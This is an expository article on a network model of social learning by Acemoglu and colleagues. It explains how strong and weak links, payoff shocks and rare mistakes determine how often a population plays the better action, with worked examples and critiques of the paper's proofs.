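# Social learning on networks: how link structure determines whether a population settles on the better action

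## The question and the model: neighbours, payoff shocks, strong and weak links

Social learning means working out what to do by watching what others do and what it earns them. The learners can be people, firms or other agents. For example, suppose each farmer in a district grows either wheat or maize. The same crop pays more for everyone, but a farmer who grows wheat does not see what maize would have earned. To find out, the farmer has to try maize or know somebody who grows it. A new pest or a shift in prices can also change which crop is better. Research on social learning in networks studies how who knows whom among such farmers affects the share who end up growing the better crop.

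Economists and sociologists draw that pattern as a graph, with a dot for each agent and a line, or link, between two agents who get news of each other. Two agents with a strong link always see each other's actions and payoffs, and are called neighbours. For example, thirty households that share a well and talk every day have strong links. A weak link carries news only occasionally, as when a farmer runs into a cousin from the next valley at a fair some years. A component is a set of agents connected to one another by paths of strong links. The thirty households form one component, and a hermit with no strong links is a component of one.

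More and faster links let a farmer who discovers the better crop pass the discovery on sooner, but they do not always help when the better crop can change. If every farmer in the district has switched to wheat, nobody can see what maize now earns, and a change in maize's favour can go unnoticed for years. The farmers can adapt only if someone is still growing maize when the change comes and the rest hear about it.

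### Granovetter's weak ties

The distinction between strong and weak links comes from sociology. Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the tie, how much they confide in each other and the favours they do each other. If A is close to both B and C, B and C very probably know each other, and Granovetter assumed for the sake of argument that they always do. A can then also reach B through C. A bridge, Granovetter's term for a tie that is the only path between two people, is therefore almost always weak. A rumour spreads further when people tell it to acquaintances, because a rumour told only to close friends keeps coming back to people who have already heard it.

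Granovetter also had data on 54 professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had found a new job through a contact. Of these, 16.7% saw the contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. These figures are only suggestive, because most people may have many more acquaintances than close friends. In that case, acquaintances would supply most of the tips even if each were no more useful than a friend. Granovetter reported this objection in a footnote but had no count of acquaintances to settle it.

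### The rules of the model

Granovetter valued weak ties for their reach. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024) builds on this idea with a model in which weak links are also useful because they are slow, so the agents at either end can go on doing different things for a while. The main results are that a population with only strong links does barely better than a coin toss when mistakes are rare, and that the best network is a star, in which weak links attach single agents to one large component. Acemoglu and colleagues first circulated the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2023 and revised it in May 2024. That appears to be the latest version, since Acemoglu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still lists it in June 2026 as a working paper with the May 2024 date. Some of the proofs are rough.

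At every moment, each of n agents takes one of two actions, Action 0 or Action 1 (planting wheat or maize, for example). The State determines which action is better, and the better action always pays exactly 1 more than the other. Payoff shocks arrive at rate λ. At each shock, a fair coin toss determines which action is better until the next one, so on average half of the shocks change nothing. If shocks arrive once a year on average, the better crop changes once every two years on average.

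Agents do not notice the shocks. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this partly implicit. They fix the gap between the two payoffs but not the level of either, and their list of the moments when an agent gets news includes neither the shock nor the agent's own income. So we have to assume that a wheat grower's income does not reveal the State, because a good year for wheat may have been an even better year for maize. If the better crop always paid 1 and the worse one 0, every farmer could infer the State from their own earnings and would not need to learn from neighbours.

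Two neighbours joined by a strong link both learn the State for certain as soon as they act differently, because each can then compare the two payoffs.

A single clock with rate γ governs all the weak links in the network. When it ticks, one usable weak link is chosen at random from those joining agents who are playing different actions, and the two agents see each other's current action and payoff. The link then carries no information during a back-off period, which ends at rate φ. Because γ is the rate for the whole network, not for each link, adding weak links changes where information arrives but not how often, as long as at least one usable weak link already joins agents playing different actions.

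Real acquaintances often meet and find that they grow the same crop, but in this model a weak link never produces such a meeting. Acemoglu and colleagues think this rule fits the idea of gossip, but they admit that they adopted it mainly for simplicity and hold that their general results do not depend on it. Without the back-off period, the same link could fire repeatedly while others never fired. Weak links are almost always usable when φ is very large, but when φ is close to 0, each works once and then almost never again.

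Trembles are rare mistakes in which one agent, picked at random, takes the action it did not intend and so learns which action is better. They occur at rate ε for the whole network, which Acemoglu and colleagues take to be much smaller than both λ and γ. They borrow the device from Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and from Young (1993), who used it to study which conventions survive in the long run. Everybody starts on Action 0, and a weak link fires only between agents who disagree, so the first piece of news has to come from a tremble. The same is true whenever the whole population has settled on one action.

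Finally, the model includes a network payoff, an extra τ that an agent gets for each strongly linked neighbour who plays the same action. For example, farmers who grow the same crop can share a harvester. Suppose a wheat farmer has four strongly linked neighbours who also grow wheat, and learns that maize pays 1 more. Switching to maize would gain the farmer 1 but lose 4τ, so the farmer switches if τ = 0.2 but stays with wheat if τ = 0.3, despite knowing that maize is the better crop.

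That comparison gives the paper's first theorem. Let d_max be the largest number of strong links that any agent has and d_min the smallest. If τ is at most 1/d_max, all the agents in a component always play the same action. When one learns something and switches, its neighbours see this and switch too, and the change spreads through the whole component at once. If τ is greater than 1/d_min, nobody ever leaves their starting action. Between these values, different parts of a component can keep playing different actions, and Acemoglu and colleagues draw an example with τ = 2/5. Their results on learning concern small τ and still hold when τ is 0.

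| Symbol | What it governs | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Payoff shocks | 1/λ |
| γ | Firing of one usable weak link between disagreeing agents | 1/γ, while such a link exists |
| φ | End of a weak link's back-off period | 1/φ |
| ε | Trembles, in the whole network | 1/ε |
| τ | Extra payoff per strongly linked neighbour on the same action | none: an amount, not a rate |

Each of the four rates belongs to a Poisson clock, which ticks at random moments and has the same chance of ticking in any short stretch of a given length. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* presents it as a simple and common way to model when arrivals enter a system. A clock with rate 2 per year ticks twice a year on average, but irregularly. The chance of no tick during a time s is e^(−rate × s), so about 14% of years pass without one. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call the clock memoryless, meaning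 that a long quiet spell doesn't make the next tick any more likely to come soon.

If two such clocks have rates a and b, the one with rate a ticks first with probability a/(a + b). If γ is three times λ, news therefore crosses a weak link between disagreeing agents before the next payoff shock with probability 3/4.

### Why nobody switches without news

Agents in the model are Bayesian, meaning they handle probabilities correctly. They are also short-sighted, so each takes the action with the highest expected payoff now and gives no weight to future payoffs.

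Suppose a farmer learns that maize is better and then hears nothing for a time s. With probability e^(−λs) there has been no payoff shock, and maize is certainly still better. Otherwise there has been at least one shock, and however many there were, the last toss of the coin left maize better with probability 1/2. Adding the two cases gives the farmer's belief that maize is still the better crop:

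e^(−λs) × 1 + (1 − e^(−λs)) × 1/2 = 1/2 + (1/2)e^(−λs)

With λ = 1, the belief in maize is about 0.68 at s = 1 and about 0.52 at s = 3, and it keeps falling towards 1/2 without going below it. The expected gain from staying with maize rather than switching to wheat is the belief in maize minus the belief in wheat, which is e^(−λs). This shrinks as s grows but is never negative, so the farmer keeps growing maize. A network payoff adds to the reason to stay, since in a component that moves together the neighbours are all growing maize too.

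The model needs a fair coin so that farmers don't change crops merely because time has passed. If each shock instead made wheat the better crop six times out of ten, an uninformed farmer's belief in maize would sink towards 0.4. With λ = 1, it would fall below 1/2 after about 1.8 units of time. Ignoring network payoffs, the farmer would then switch to wheat without hearing from anyone, and a component could correct itself through the passage of time alone.

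The formula accounts only for the passing of time. Silence is evidence too, because if wheat had overtaken maize, the agent might have heard by now through somebody's tremble or over a weak link. Acemoglu and colleagues do not work out the exact belief, which they say is possible only in special cases. They set out to prove that the belief stays above 1/2, arguing that silence can only strengthen an agent's confidence in the action it already plays. The printed proof writes the belief as an integral over the time that has passed but does not divide by the length of that time, so the expression is not a probability as it stands. If we read it as an average of quantities that never fall below 1/2, which seems to be what they intended, the conclusion follows.

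An agent changes its action only when it trembles, when a weak link attached to it fires, or when a strongly linked neighbour changes its own action. The neighbour's change must also have one of these three causes, so every change of action in the network traces back to a tremble or the firing of a weak link.

This conclusion depends a good deal on agents being short-sighted. A farmer who cared about next year might plant a field of maize to learn how it does, and he gives up little by doing so exactly when his old information is out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues consider agents who multiply later payoffs by a discount factor β for each tick of a clock with rate 1, and show that nobody experiments if β is below τd_min/(2 + τd_max). They present this as an extension of all their results to agents who look ahead, but the range is narrow. A component moves together only if τd_max is at most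 1, and then the bound cannot exceed 1/3. If even one agent in the network has no strong links, as with the single agents around the edge of a star, d_min and the bound are both 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more patient agents, whom the theorem does not cover, might still decline to experiment.

### Measuring how well a population does

To compare networks, Acemoglu and colleagues look at the population at each payoff shock, just before the coin decides the better action afresh, and record the share of agents who are playing the better action:

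S_k = (number of agents playing the better action at shock k) / n

Long-run average welfare, S, is the average of this share over a very long run of shocks. (The paper defines S as the limit of S_k. The share itself never settles down, so the limit must be that of its expected value, which the proof computes.) S would be 1 if everyone were always right and 1/2 if agents tossed coins. A district that always grew wheat would also get 1/2, because wheat is the better crop half of the time. S excludes the network payoff, so a population does not score higher merely for acting alike.

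S is measured just before a shock, when the population has had as long as it will get to adjust, but it also equals the share of agents on the better action averaged over all time. *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, a paper in operations research, proves that the fraction of Poisson arrivals that find a system in a given state equals the long-run fraction of time the system spends in that state, provided the system cannot anticipate future arrivals. Payoff shocks arrive on a Poisson clock, and no agent in this model can foresee them.

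Looking only at shocks makes S much easier to calculate. Links fire and agents switch in varying orders between shocks, but S depends only on the situation at each shock. That situation is called a configuration, and it consists entirely of which action each agent plays, which action is better, and which weak links are usable. The probabilities for the next configuration depend only on the present one, so the sequence of configurations is a Markov chain.

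To illustrate one step of the chain, suppose three villages of equal size, A, B and C, each form a component, and weak links join A to B and B to C. When a shock occurs, A grows maize, B and C grow wheat, and both links are usable. Ignore trembles and let γ = λ, so that a weak link that can fire does so before the next shock with probability 1/2.

A and B are the only linked farmers growing different crops. If the coin comes up maize, their link fires before the next shock with probability 1/2. If it fires, B changes to maize, and the link between B and C, who now grow different crops, has its own even chance of firing before the shock. The share of farmers on the better crop at the next shock is therefore 1/3 with probability 1/2, 2/3 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4, or about 0.58 on average. If the coin comes up wheat, the share is 2/3 or 1 with equal probability, or about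 0.83 on average. The average over both results of the toss is about 0.71.

This is not yet S, because the villages will not always start from the same state. The example began in a diverse state, one in which both actions are in use in the network. With probability 3/8 it ends in a uniform state, with all three villages on one crop, and they can then learn about the other crop only through a tremble.

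What remains is to find how often the chain visits each configuration in the long run. These long-run frequencies are the chain's stationary distribution. Trembles guarantee that there is exactly one: however unlikely the sequence of mistakes, the population can get from any configuration that arises to any other, at least when τ is small, so where it began stops mattering. In their second theorem, Acemoglu and colleagues write η_q for the long-run frequency of configuration q and f(q) for the share of agents who play the better action in it, and obtain

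S = Σ η_q f(q)

with the sum running over all configurations. Even the three villages have 64 of them: eight ways to assign crops, two possibilities for the better crop, and four combinations of usable links. For larger networks nobody writes out the list. Acemoglu and colleagues lump configurations together, for instance into those where everyone is right, those where everyone is wrong and those where the population is split, and work with the frequencies of the groups.

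### What the model leaves out

Apart from what a rare tremble reveals, the agents learn about the State only by watching others. Much of the literature also gives each agent a private signal, such as a soil test or a hunch that is right more often than not. The difficulty then is that people who follow the crowd stop acting on their private information. The two difficulties can occur together. Levy, Pęski and Vieille (2024), in *Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment*, show that a society can respond to changes in the State only if its members regularly act on fresh information, which severely limits what anyone can gain from observing others.

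Payoffs in the model change over time, but agents observe them exactly, so an agent who sees a neighbour using the other action learns at once which action is currently better. In other work, the better action never changes, but each payoff depends partly on luck. People may then settle too early on too little evidence. For example, a farmer who has one bad harvest of the better crop may give it up for good.

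In this model, network payoffs are small enough that an agent who learns the State acts on it. In coordination games, by contrast, most or all of the payoff comes from matching one's neighbours, so a farmer may know that maize would be better for everyone and still be right not to plant it alone.

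## One connected group with only strong links

If the whole district is one component with no weak links, news travels as fast as the model allows. Yet S is only 0.505 when there is one payoff shock per unit of time and one tremble per hundred units, according to the formula that Acemoglu and colleagues prove for such a district.

### Why a component acts as one

Start with everyone growing wheat at a time when maize is better. A farmer with d neighbours trembles, plants maize and sees that it pays 1 more. Keeping maize means gaining 1 and losing τd, because all d neighbours still grow wheat. The farmer therefore keeps maize if τ is below 1/d. The best-connected farmer has the most to lose, so if τ is below 1/d_max, any farmer in the component will act on such a discovery. (At exactly 1/d_max the best-connected farmers are indifferent, and we can take it that they switch.)

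The neighbours now see both crops, so they know the State too. A neighbour with d strong links is linked to at least one maize grower and at most d − 1 wheat growers. By switching, that neighbour gains at least 1 + τ and loses at most τ(d − 1), which is less than 1, so the neighbour switches. The neighbour's own neighbours then face the same comparison, and maize spreads at once through the whole component. If the tremble had come while wheat was better, the farmer would have seen maize do worse and switched straight back to wheat.

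This proves the first half of Theorem 1, that all farmers in a component choose the same action when τ is at most 1/d_max. It holds even at τ = 0, when farmers gain nothing from matching each other, because shared information is enough to make them choose alike. The theorem states the correct threshold, 1/d_max, but the printed proof gives the condition for switching as τ ≤ 1/d_min, which is too weak. Suppose τ is 0.5, the least connected farmer has one neighbour, and another farmer has ten. The proof's condition is met, but if one of the ten switches to maize, the farmer with ten neighbours would gain 1.5 by following and lose 4.5.

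### When matching the neighbours matters more

If τ is above 1/d_min, even the least connected farmer loses more than 1 by changing when none of their neighbours do. So a farmer who trembles and finds that maize is better goes back to wheat. Everyone stays on Action 0 forever, and S is exactly 1/2.

This second half of Theorem 1 assumes that each farmer takes the neighbours' present crops as given, so that farmers never switch together. Acemoglu and colleagues do not state this assumption. Suppose a hundred farmers are all neighbours of one another, with τ = 0.1, and one tremble shows all of them that maize is better. A farmer who switched alone would gain 1 and lose 9.9, but if all hundred switched at once, each would gain 1 and lose nothing. Everyone growing maize is therefore also an equilibrium, and the theorem does not hold without the assumption. The same problem is more severe in coordination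 games.

In a ring or a complete graph, where everybody has the same number of neighbours, the two thresholds are equal. In other networks they differ, and members of one component can then settle on different actions. In a star of strong links, with one farmer at the hub and 99 outer farmers who know only the hub, the thresholds are 1/99 and 1. If τ is 0.5, an outer farmer who happens to try maize when it is better keeps growing it, because the gain of 1 exceeds the loss of 0.5. The hub sees this and learns that maize is better, but stays with wheat because the other 98 neighbours grow it. Those 98 see only the hub growing wheat, so they don't learn that maize is better.

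In the example that Acemoglu and colleagues draw at τ = 2/5, the left side of a component plays Action 1 and the right side plays Action 0. The same kind of split can persist in a simpler network of two groups of five farmers, where strong links join every pair within a group and a single strong link joins the groups. One group grows maize, the other wheat, and maize is better. The wheat farmer at the end of the connecting link sees both payoffs every day. Staying with wheat brings 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from matching, while maize would bring 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the farmer stays, and so does the rest of the group. If wheat becomes the better crop, the maize farmers stay with maize for the same reason.

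So strong links do not always eliminate diversity. But diversity does not help the farmers in this example, since five of the ten are right and five are wrong at every moment, and S is 1/2. Diversity can raise S only if someone who learns of the better action is willing to switch to it. The split also has to exist from the start. In this network 1/d_min is 1/4, less than 0.4, so ten farmers who all started on wheat would never switch away from it one by one.

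### Right together or wrong together

From here on τ is at most 1/d_max, so the component moves as one. At any moment either all its members are right or all are wrong, and two rates describe how they pass between these situations:

- From right to wrong, at rate λ/2. Payoff shocks arrive at rate λ, and half of them change the better action.
- From wrong to right, at rate λ/2 + ε. Half of the shocks bring the State back round to what the group is doing anyway, and any tremble reveals the mistake.

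A tremble while the group is right only confirms what everyone believes. In the long run the group must go from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. If p is the share of time that it is right, then

p × λ/2 = (1 − p) × (λ/2 + ε)

and solving for p gives

S = p = (λ/2 + ε)/(λ + ε) = 1/2 + ε/(2(λ + ε)).

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.51/1.01, or about 0.505. Without trembles it would be exactly 1/2, because the group would be right only by chance, with the State as likely to differ from the group's action as to match it.

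Acemoglu and colleagues derive the same formula, their Theorem 3, by looking only at the moments of the payoff shocks. Let q be the probability that a tremble comes before the next shock. Both arrive as Poisson processes, so q = ε/(λ + ε). After a shock, the coin leaves the group on the better action with probability 1/2, and the group is then still right when the next shock comes. With probability 1/2 the coin leaves it on the worse action, and it is right by the next shock only if a tremble comes first. The chance of being right at the next shock is therefore 1/2 + q/2, which equals the S above. This chance is the same whether the group was right or wrong at the previous shock, so success at one shock does not make success at the next more likely.

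The share of farmers on the better crop is always either 0 or 1, so an S of 0.505 means that all of them grow the better crop about half the time and the worse crop the rest of the time. For a district that has to feed itself, years in which every field has the worse crop may be much worse than the average suggests.

### Why the shape drops out, and why splitting hurts

The formula does not depend on who is linked to whom. A ring of a hundred farmers, a complete graph and a strongly linked star all score 0.505, as long as τ is small enough for all three. At τ = 0.1 the ring would still reach 0.505, because each farmer there has only two neighbours, but the complete graph would be stuck on its first crop. Strong links carry news instantly, so the network's shape does not affect how fast news spreads. Even if news travelled more slowly, shape would make little difference, because the group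 is held back mainly by how rarely useful discoveries occur. If the unit of time were a year and news took a day to pass from one farmer to the next, a discovery would need 50 days to get round the ring and one day to cross the complete graph, but useful discoveries come about two centuries apart.

Cutting the group into unlinked parts does lower S. A part with half of the farmers gets only half of the network's trembles and no longer hears of the rest. If there are k equal parts, each has trembles at rate ε/k, and

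S = 1/2 + ε/(2(kλ + ε)).

With the same λ and ε, S is about 0.5025 if the hundred farmers are split into two equal parts, 0.5005 if they are split into ten, and 0.50005 if every farmer is isolated. An uneven split lowers S less than an even one. If one part keeps 90 of the farmers, S is about 0.504, because nine in ten trembles still reach 90 farmers.

Acemoglu and colleagues state Theorem 3 as an upper limit on S for every network without weak links, but their proof treats the whole network as one component. The calculation for separate components supplies the missing case. Trembles occur in each component at a rate of at most ε, so no component can do better than the undivided group.

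Unlike the undivided group, the two halves can grow different crops, even though their S is so close to 1/2. Each half keeps the crop that was better at its own last tremble, and those trembles are usually many payoff shocks apart. In the long run, the halves grow different crops about 49.75% of the time. Whenever they do, one half is growing the better crop, and the other could copy it if a link connected them.

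### How long a group waits to be corrected

Suppose everyone has just learned which crop is better and is growing it. The average time before a tremble shows them that their choice is no longer right is longer than 1/ε, the average wait for any tremble, because trembles that come while the group is still right don't count.

A tremble can correct the group only while the group is on the wrong action. Corrections arrive at rate ε during that time, so the group spends 1/ε on the wrong action on average before one comes, which is 100 units with λ = 1 and ε = 0.01. This time is split into separate spells, each of which ends with either a tremble, at rate 0.01, or a change in the State, at rate 0.5. The tremble comes first in one spell out of 51, so on average it takes 51 wrong spells to get a correction. The other 50 end because the State changes to match the group's action. Each wrong spell follows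 a right one that lasts 2/λ = 2 units on average, so the group spends an average of 102 units on the right action before the correction.

The total is 202. In general, the right spells add up to 1/ε + 2/λ and the wrong ones to 1/ε, so

expected wait = 2/ε + 2/λ.

If everyone starts out wrong, the wait is shorter by one right spell, or 2/ε = 200 units. After the correction everyone is right and the cycle starts again. This provides a check on the earlier result, since 102/202 is 0.505, the same as S.

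The waits vary a lot around this average. More than a third are longer than 202 units, and about one in twelve is longer than 500.

This calculation also applies to a network with many components. Weak links have no effect when everyone takes the same action, so a population that has settled on one action waits just as long for a tremble to start a useful change as it would if the network were a single component. The change at first reaches only the trembler's own component.

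### What the result rests on

The result is only as strong as the assumption that trembles are rare. This is how S and the wait change with ε when λ = 1:

| Tremble rate ε | S | Expected wait from all right to a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | 2,002 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 2.2 |

When trembles are as common as shocks, S is 0.75. The coin leaves the group on the wrong action after half of the shocks, and in half of those cases the next shock comes before a tremble, so the group is wrong at a quarter of all shocks. To be right 90% of the time, it would need four trembles for every shock. The formula ignores any loss from the tremble itself because it assumes the farmer corrects it at once. That hardly matters when ε is small, but with ten trembles a year and crops that stay in the ground for a season, the trembles themselves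 would lower the farmers' payoffs.

ε is the rate of mistakes for the whole group, so whether a small ε is plausible depends on the group's size. If each farmer had a separate clock and made a mistake once a century, a thousand farmers would make ten mistakes a year. With one shock a year, S would be 0.955 if they formed a single component and 0.505 if they were isolated and each relied on their own mistakes, so strong links would help a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues rule this out by using one clock for the whole network. Their theorem is best read as a result about groups in which hardly anyone ever makes a mistake. It does not imply that a large, closely linked population does badly whenever each member seldom errs.

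The other assumption is that agents have no other source of news. If an outside adviser visited the component at rate r and told everyone which crop was better, r would add to ε in the formula. A continuing supply of private information also helps, but it may not solve the problem. Levy and colleagues find that a consensus among agents with such information still lags behind changes in the State. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) models agents who make noisy observations of a switching environment. In that model, whether a given weight on social influence helps a group or keeps it stuck on one choice depends on the noise and on how often the environment switches.

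Farmers who looked ahead could also get new information by deliberately planting the other crop. After any trial, the chance that the group is right s units of time later is 1/2 + (1/2)e^(−λs), just as for the single farmer's belief. The part above 1/2 adds up over time to 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, a trial made when the old information is no longer useful therefore brings each farmer about half a unit of payoff, as long as no other news is likely to arrive soon. For a thousand farmers the total is about 500 units, but the farmer who runs the trial receives only half a unit and alone gives up the network payoff while the trial lasts. One farmer who always kept a strip of the other crop would help the group even more, since the neighbours would see every change in the State as it happened and the whole component would follow at once.

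## Islands joined by weak links

A weak link between the two halves of a divided district lets the half with the worse crop copy the other, without forcing the two to act alike at every moment. The link raises S above the level for isolated halves. But if it is always usable, the two halves still do slightly worse than they would as a single component.

### Two farmers

The smallest case is two farmers joined by either a strong or a weak link. Let λ = 1 and ε = 0.01 again, and let φ be very large, so that the weak link is always usable.

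Suppose both farmers grow wheat when maize is better, and one of them trembles and discovers this. If their link is strong, the other farmer switches at once. If it is weak, the other farmer keeps growing wheat until the link fires or that farmer also trembles, which takes slightly less than 1/γ on average. While they disagree, exactly one of them is right, even if the State changes, so they do no better than tossing a coin. They do better only when both have just learned the State, and the weak link delays this.

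The delay lowers S only slightly. A strongly linked pair averages 202 units of time between corrections. A weak link with γ = 10 adds 0.1 to this average and lowers S from 0.504950 to 0.504948. With γ = 0.1, S is about 0.5047. If the link never fires, S is 0.5025, the same as for two isolated farmers.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the weak link is worse by comparing how often each pair is right at a payoff shock. Let q = ε/(λ + ε) be the chance that a tremble comes before the next shock. In both networks, the long-run frequency of "both wrong" is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times that of "both right". The weakly linked pair is also split some of the time, which lowers its frequency of "both right" by t and lowers S by tq/(1 + q). With these rates, q is about 0.01, so the loss in S is about 1% of t.

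They conclude that weak links have to add channels of information rather than replace strong links. The numbers for the two farmers fit this conclusion. Adding a weak link between unlinked farmers raises S from 0.5025 to almost 0.505, while replacing a strong link with a weak one lowers S.

### Many equal islands

Perhaps two farmers are too few to benefit from disagreeing, because one of them is always wrong. With a thousand villages, a few could keep growing the less popular crop while most grow the better one. To see whether this helps, suppose that M villages of equal size each form a component, and that weak links connect them all, directly or through other villages. Suppose also that the weak links are always usable and that τ is small enough for each village to act as one. The formula for S below follows from the rates in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, but does not appear in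 their paper.

Start with every village growing wheat when maize is better. A farmer trembles, and that farmer's village switches to maize, so one village is right. Let k be the number of villages that are right. Until they all agree again, k changes in two ways:

- It rises by one at rate γ. At least one weak link joins a right village to a wrong one, and when such a link fires, the wrong village switches.
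- It changes from k to M − k at rate λ/2, because a change in the State makes every right village wrong and every wrong village right.

Trembles can also correct a village during this time, but they happen so much less often than weak links fire that we can ignore them. The disagreement can then end only with every village right, because when two villages grow different crops, one of them must be growing the better one.

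Let T_k be the expected total time with exactly k villages right, from the tremble until everyone agrees. The network must enter each of these situations as often as it leaves it. For k from 2 to M − 1, this means

γT_(k−1) + (λ/2)T_(M−k) = γT_k + (λ/2)T_k.

The left side counts arrivals, from a weak link firing when k − 1 villages are right or from a change in the State when M − k are right. The right side counts departures. For k = 1, the tremble that started the disagreement takes the place of the weak link:

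1 + (λ/2)T_(M−1) = γT_1 + (λ/2)T_1.

The only solution to these equations is T_k = 1/γ for every k. So the network spends as much time on average with 10 of its 1,000 villages right as with 500 or 990. The average share of villages that are right during a disagreement is therefore exactly 1/2, as it was for the two farmers. Changes in the State can make an individual disagreement much shorter or longer, but they do not affect the average length, which is (M − 1)/γ.

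The rest of the cycle is the wait in a uniform state, which takes 2/ε + 2/λ on average and during which everyone is right for 1/ε + 2/λ. Adding half of the time spent in disagreement and dividing by the length of the whole cycle gives

S ≈ 1/2 + (1/λ)/(2/ε + 2/λ + (M − 1)/γ).

For M = 1 this is the formula for a single component. For larger M the denominator is larger, so S is smaller. With λ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 10, the results are:

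| Villages (M) | Average length of a disagreement | Share of time in diverse states | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.5050 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.5049 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 5% | 0.5047 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 33% | 0.5033 |
| 10,000 | 999.9 | 83% | 0.5008 |

Including trembles during disagreements would not change any value of S in the table.

With 10,000 villages, both crops are in use most of the time, yet S is closer to 1/2 than in any other row. At time s after a village switches to the better crop, its probability of being right is e^(−λs) higher than if it had not switched, a gain that adds up to 1/λ over time. In each cycle, one village switches because of the tremble and M − 1 switches follow from weak links, so each village makes one such switch on average. The gain per village per cycle is therefore the same for every M, but a cycle takes longer in a district with more villages, so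 the gain is spread over more time.

By the same arithmetic, a population can do well after one payoff shock but poorly in the long run. For the three villages A, B and C, with γ = λ = 1, the expected share on the better crop one shock after a disagreement was about 0.71. But if ε = 0.01 and the links are always usable, the villages disagree for only 2 time units in every 204, and the long-run average S is 0.505.

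Faster weak links raise S towards 0.50495, the value for a single component, but never past it. With a thousand villages, increasing γ from 10 to 100 raises S from 0.5033 to 0.5047. The same limit applies if γ grows with the number of villages, as it might if each village had its own contacts with the outside. With a thousand villages and γ = 1,000, disagreements last about one unit of time on average, and S is 0.5049.

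The pattern of weak links makes no difference either. S is the same for a chain of villages, a ring, and a network in which every village has a weak link to every other. Whenever the villages disagree, at least one link joins a right village to a wrong one, and one such link is enough for news to arrive at the full rate γ. Acemoglu and colleagues use the same reasoning in a lemma showing that the long-run frequency of having k components right does not depend on how the weak links join them. They do not calculate those frequencies.

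Separate villages are less likely to nearly all be wrong, an advantage that S leaves out. A single component is entirely wrong about 50% of the time. With a thousand villages, the chance that fewer than a tenth are right is about 36%, because the villages are often split between the two crops. With 10,000 villages, the chance is about 17%. For a district that has to feed itself, this lower risk may be worth a slightly lower average.

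### The comparison of cliques

These results seem to contradict a comparison in the May 2024 version of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper. They compare two networks of cliques, which are groups where every pair of agents has a strong link. Weak links join the cliques in one network, and strong links join them in the other. The paper states that as the network grows, the weakly linked cliques do better, provided that weak links fire often enough.

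Their argument starts with half of the cliques playing each action. They assume that weak links are always usable and that trembles are much rarer than weak-link firings, which are much rarer than payoff shocks. This last condition is hard to reconcile with the requirement that weak links fire often enough. They argue that as the number of cliques goes to infinity, the network stays close to an even split, with slightly more than half of the cliques playing the better action. They put S at 1/2 plus a term of order γ/(γ + λ), which is much larger than the gain of about ε/(2λ) that trembles give a single component.

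The main problem is that this term is small. On average, γ/λ weak links fire between one payoff shock and the next, and each firing corrects one of the M cliques. So when the cliques are split almost evenly, the share that are right exceeds 1/2 by only about γ/(λM), which goes to zero as M grows. With more than about 2γ/ε cliques, this excess is smaller than what a single component gains from trembles, even if the cliques never agree.

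With fewer cliques, an even split can be better than a single component while it lasts. Suppose there are 20 cliques, with λ = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. The State changes about five times for every weak link that fires, so the number of right cliques drifts up and down, and all 20 take about 850 units of time on average to agree. Over that period, the average share of cliques that are right is about 0.504, compared with 0.5005 for a single component.

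But the 20 cliques do not return to an even split after they agree. They wait an average of 2,002 units for a tremble that reveals a mistake, and it corrects only one clique rather than the ten needed for an even split. The resulting disagreement averages about 190 units, and the average share right during it is only 1/2. Over many cycles, S is slightly below 0.5005. Since S does not depend on the starting point, the proof shows at most that a network can do well for a while if something outside the model has already divided it evenly.

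### An upper limit for island networks

Acemoglu and colleagues also have a result for islands of any size (Proposition 1). They use it to explain what makes an island network adapt well, but it gives only an upper limit on S. It can therefore show that a network does badly, but not that it does well.

The limit depends on two quantities. Let p be the probability that a network in a diverse state at one payoff shock has everyone right by the next. (The printed definition leaves out a division needed to make p a conditional probability, but the proof uses it as one.) Let μ be the share of all agents who live on the largest islands, counting as many islands as γ/λ rounded up, or all of them if there are fewer. The proposition can then be written as

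S ≤ [p(2 + λ/ε) + 1/2 + μ] / [1 + 2p(1 + λ/ε)].

The proof divides the configurations at payoff shocks into those where everyone is right, everyone is wrong, or the network is diverse. Only a tremble can take the network out of a uniform state, and a diverse state ends only when everyone is right. The long-run frequency of diverse states is then 1 divided by the denominator above, so both actions are in use more of the time when p is smaller.

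The remaining step is to bound the share of agents who are right in a diverse state, and the proof uses the bound 1/2 + μ. The network would average 1/2 if no weak link fired. About γ/λ weak links fire between shocks, so the proof adds μ, the share of agents on that many of the largest islands, as if the news always reached those islands and everyone on them had been wrong before. Some of these agents are already included in the 1/2, so the proof counts them twice.

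As a result, 1/2 + μ can be as high as 1.5, although a share of agents cannot exceed 1. The sum is above 1 whenever the islands counted in μ hold more than half of the agents. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend networks whose largest islands hold most of the agents, and for those networks this part of the limit places no restriction on the share.

The proposition is still useful if we cap 1/2 + μ at 1. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, if everyone always agreed by the next shock, p would be 1 and S could be no higher than about 0.507. For S to reach 0.9, p would have to be no more than about 1 in 800, so a disagreement would have to last through about 800 payoff shocks on average. This quantifies one of the lessons Acemoglu and colleagues draw, that news must not travel so fast that everyone soon agrees.

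News must also travel fast enough to be useful. If weak links never fire, p and μ are both 0 and the limit is 1/2, apart from the small effect of trembles. Separate islands may then keep using both actions indefinitely, but nobody learns from comparing them.

Equal islands with links that are always usable cannot meet both requirements. For a thousand villages with γ = 10, p and μ are each about 0.01, and the proposition limits S to 0.507, close to the 0.503 that the equal-islands formula gives. When M is much larger than γ/λ, both p and μ are close to γ/(λM). Adding villages lowers p, so disagreements last longer, but it also lowers μ, so the news reaches a smaller share of the population before the next shock. Making the weak links faster raises both p and μ.

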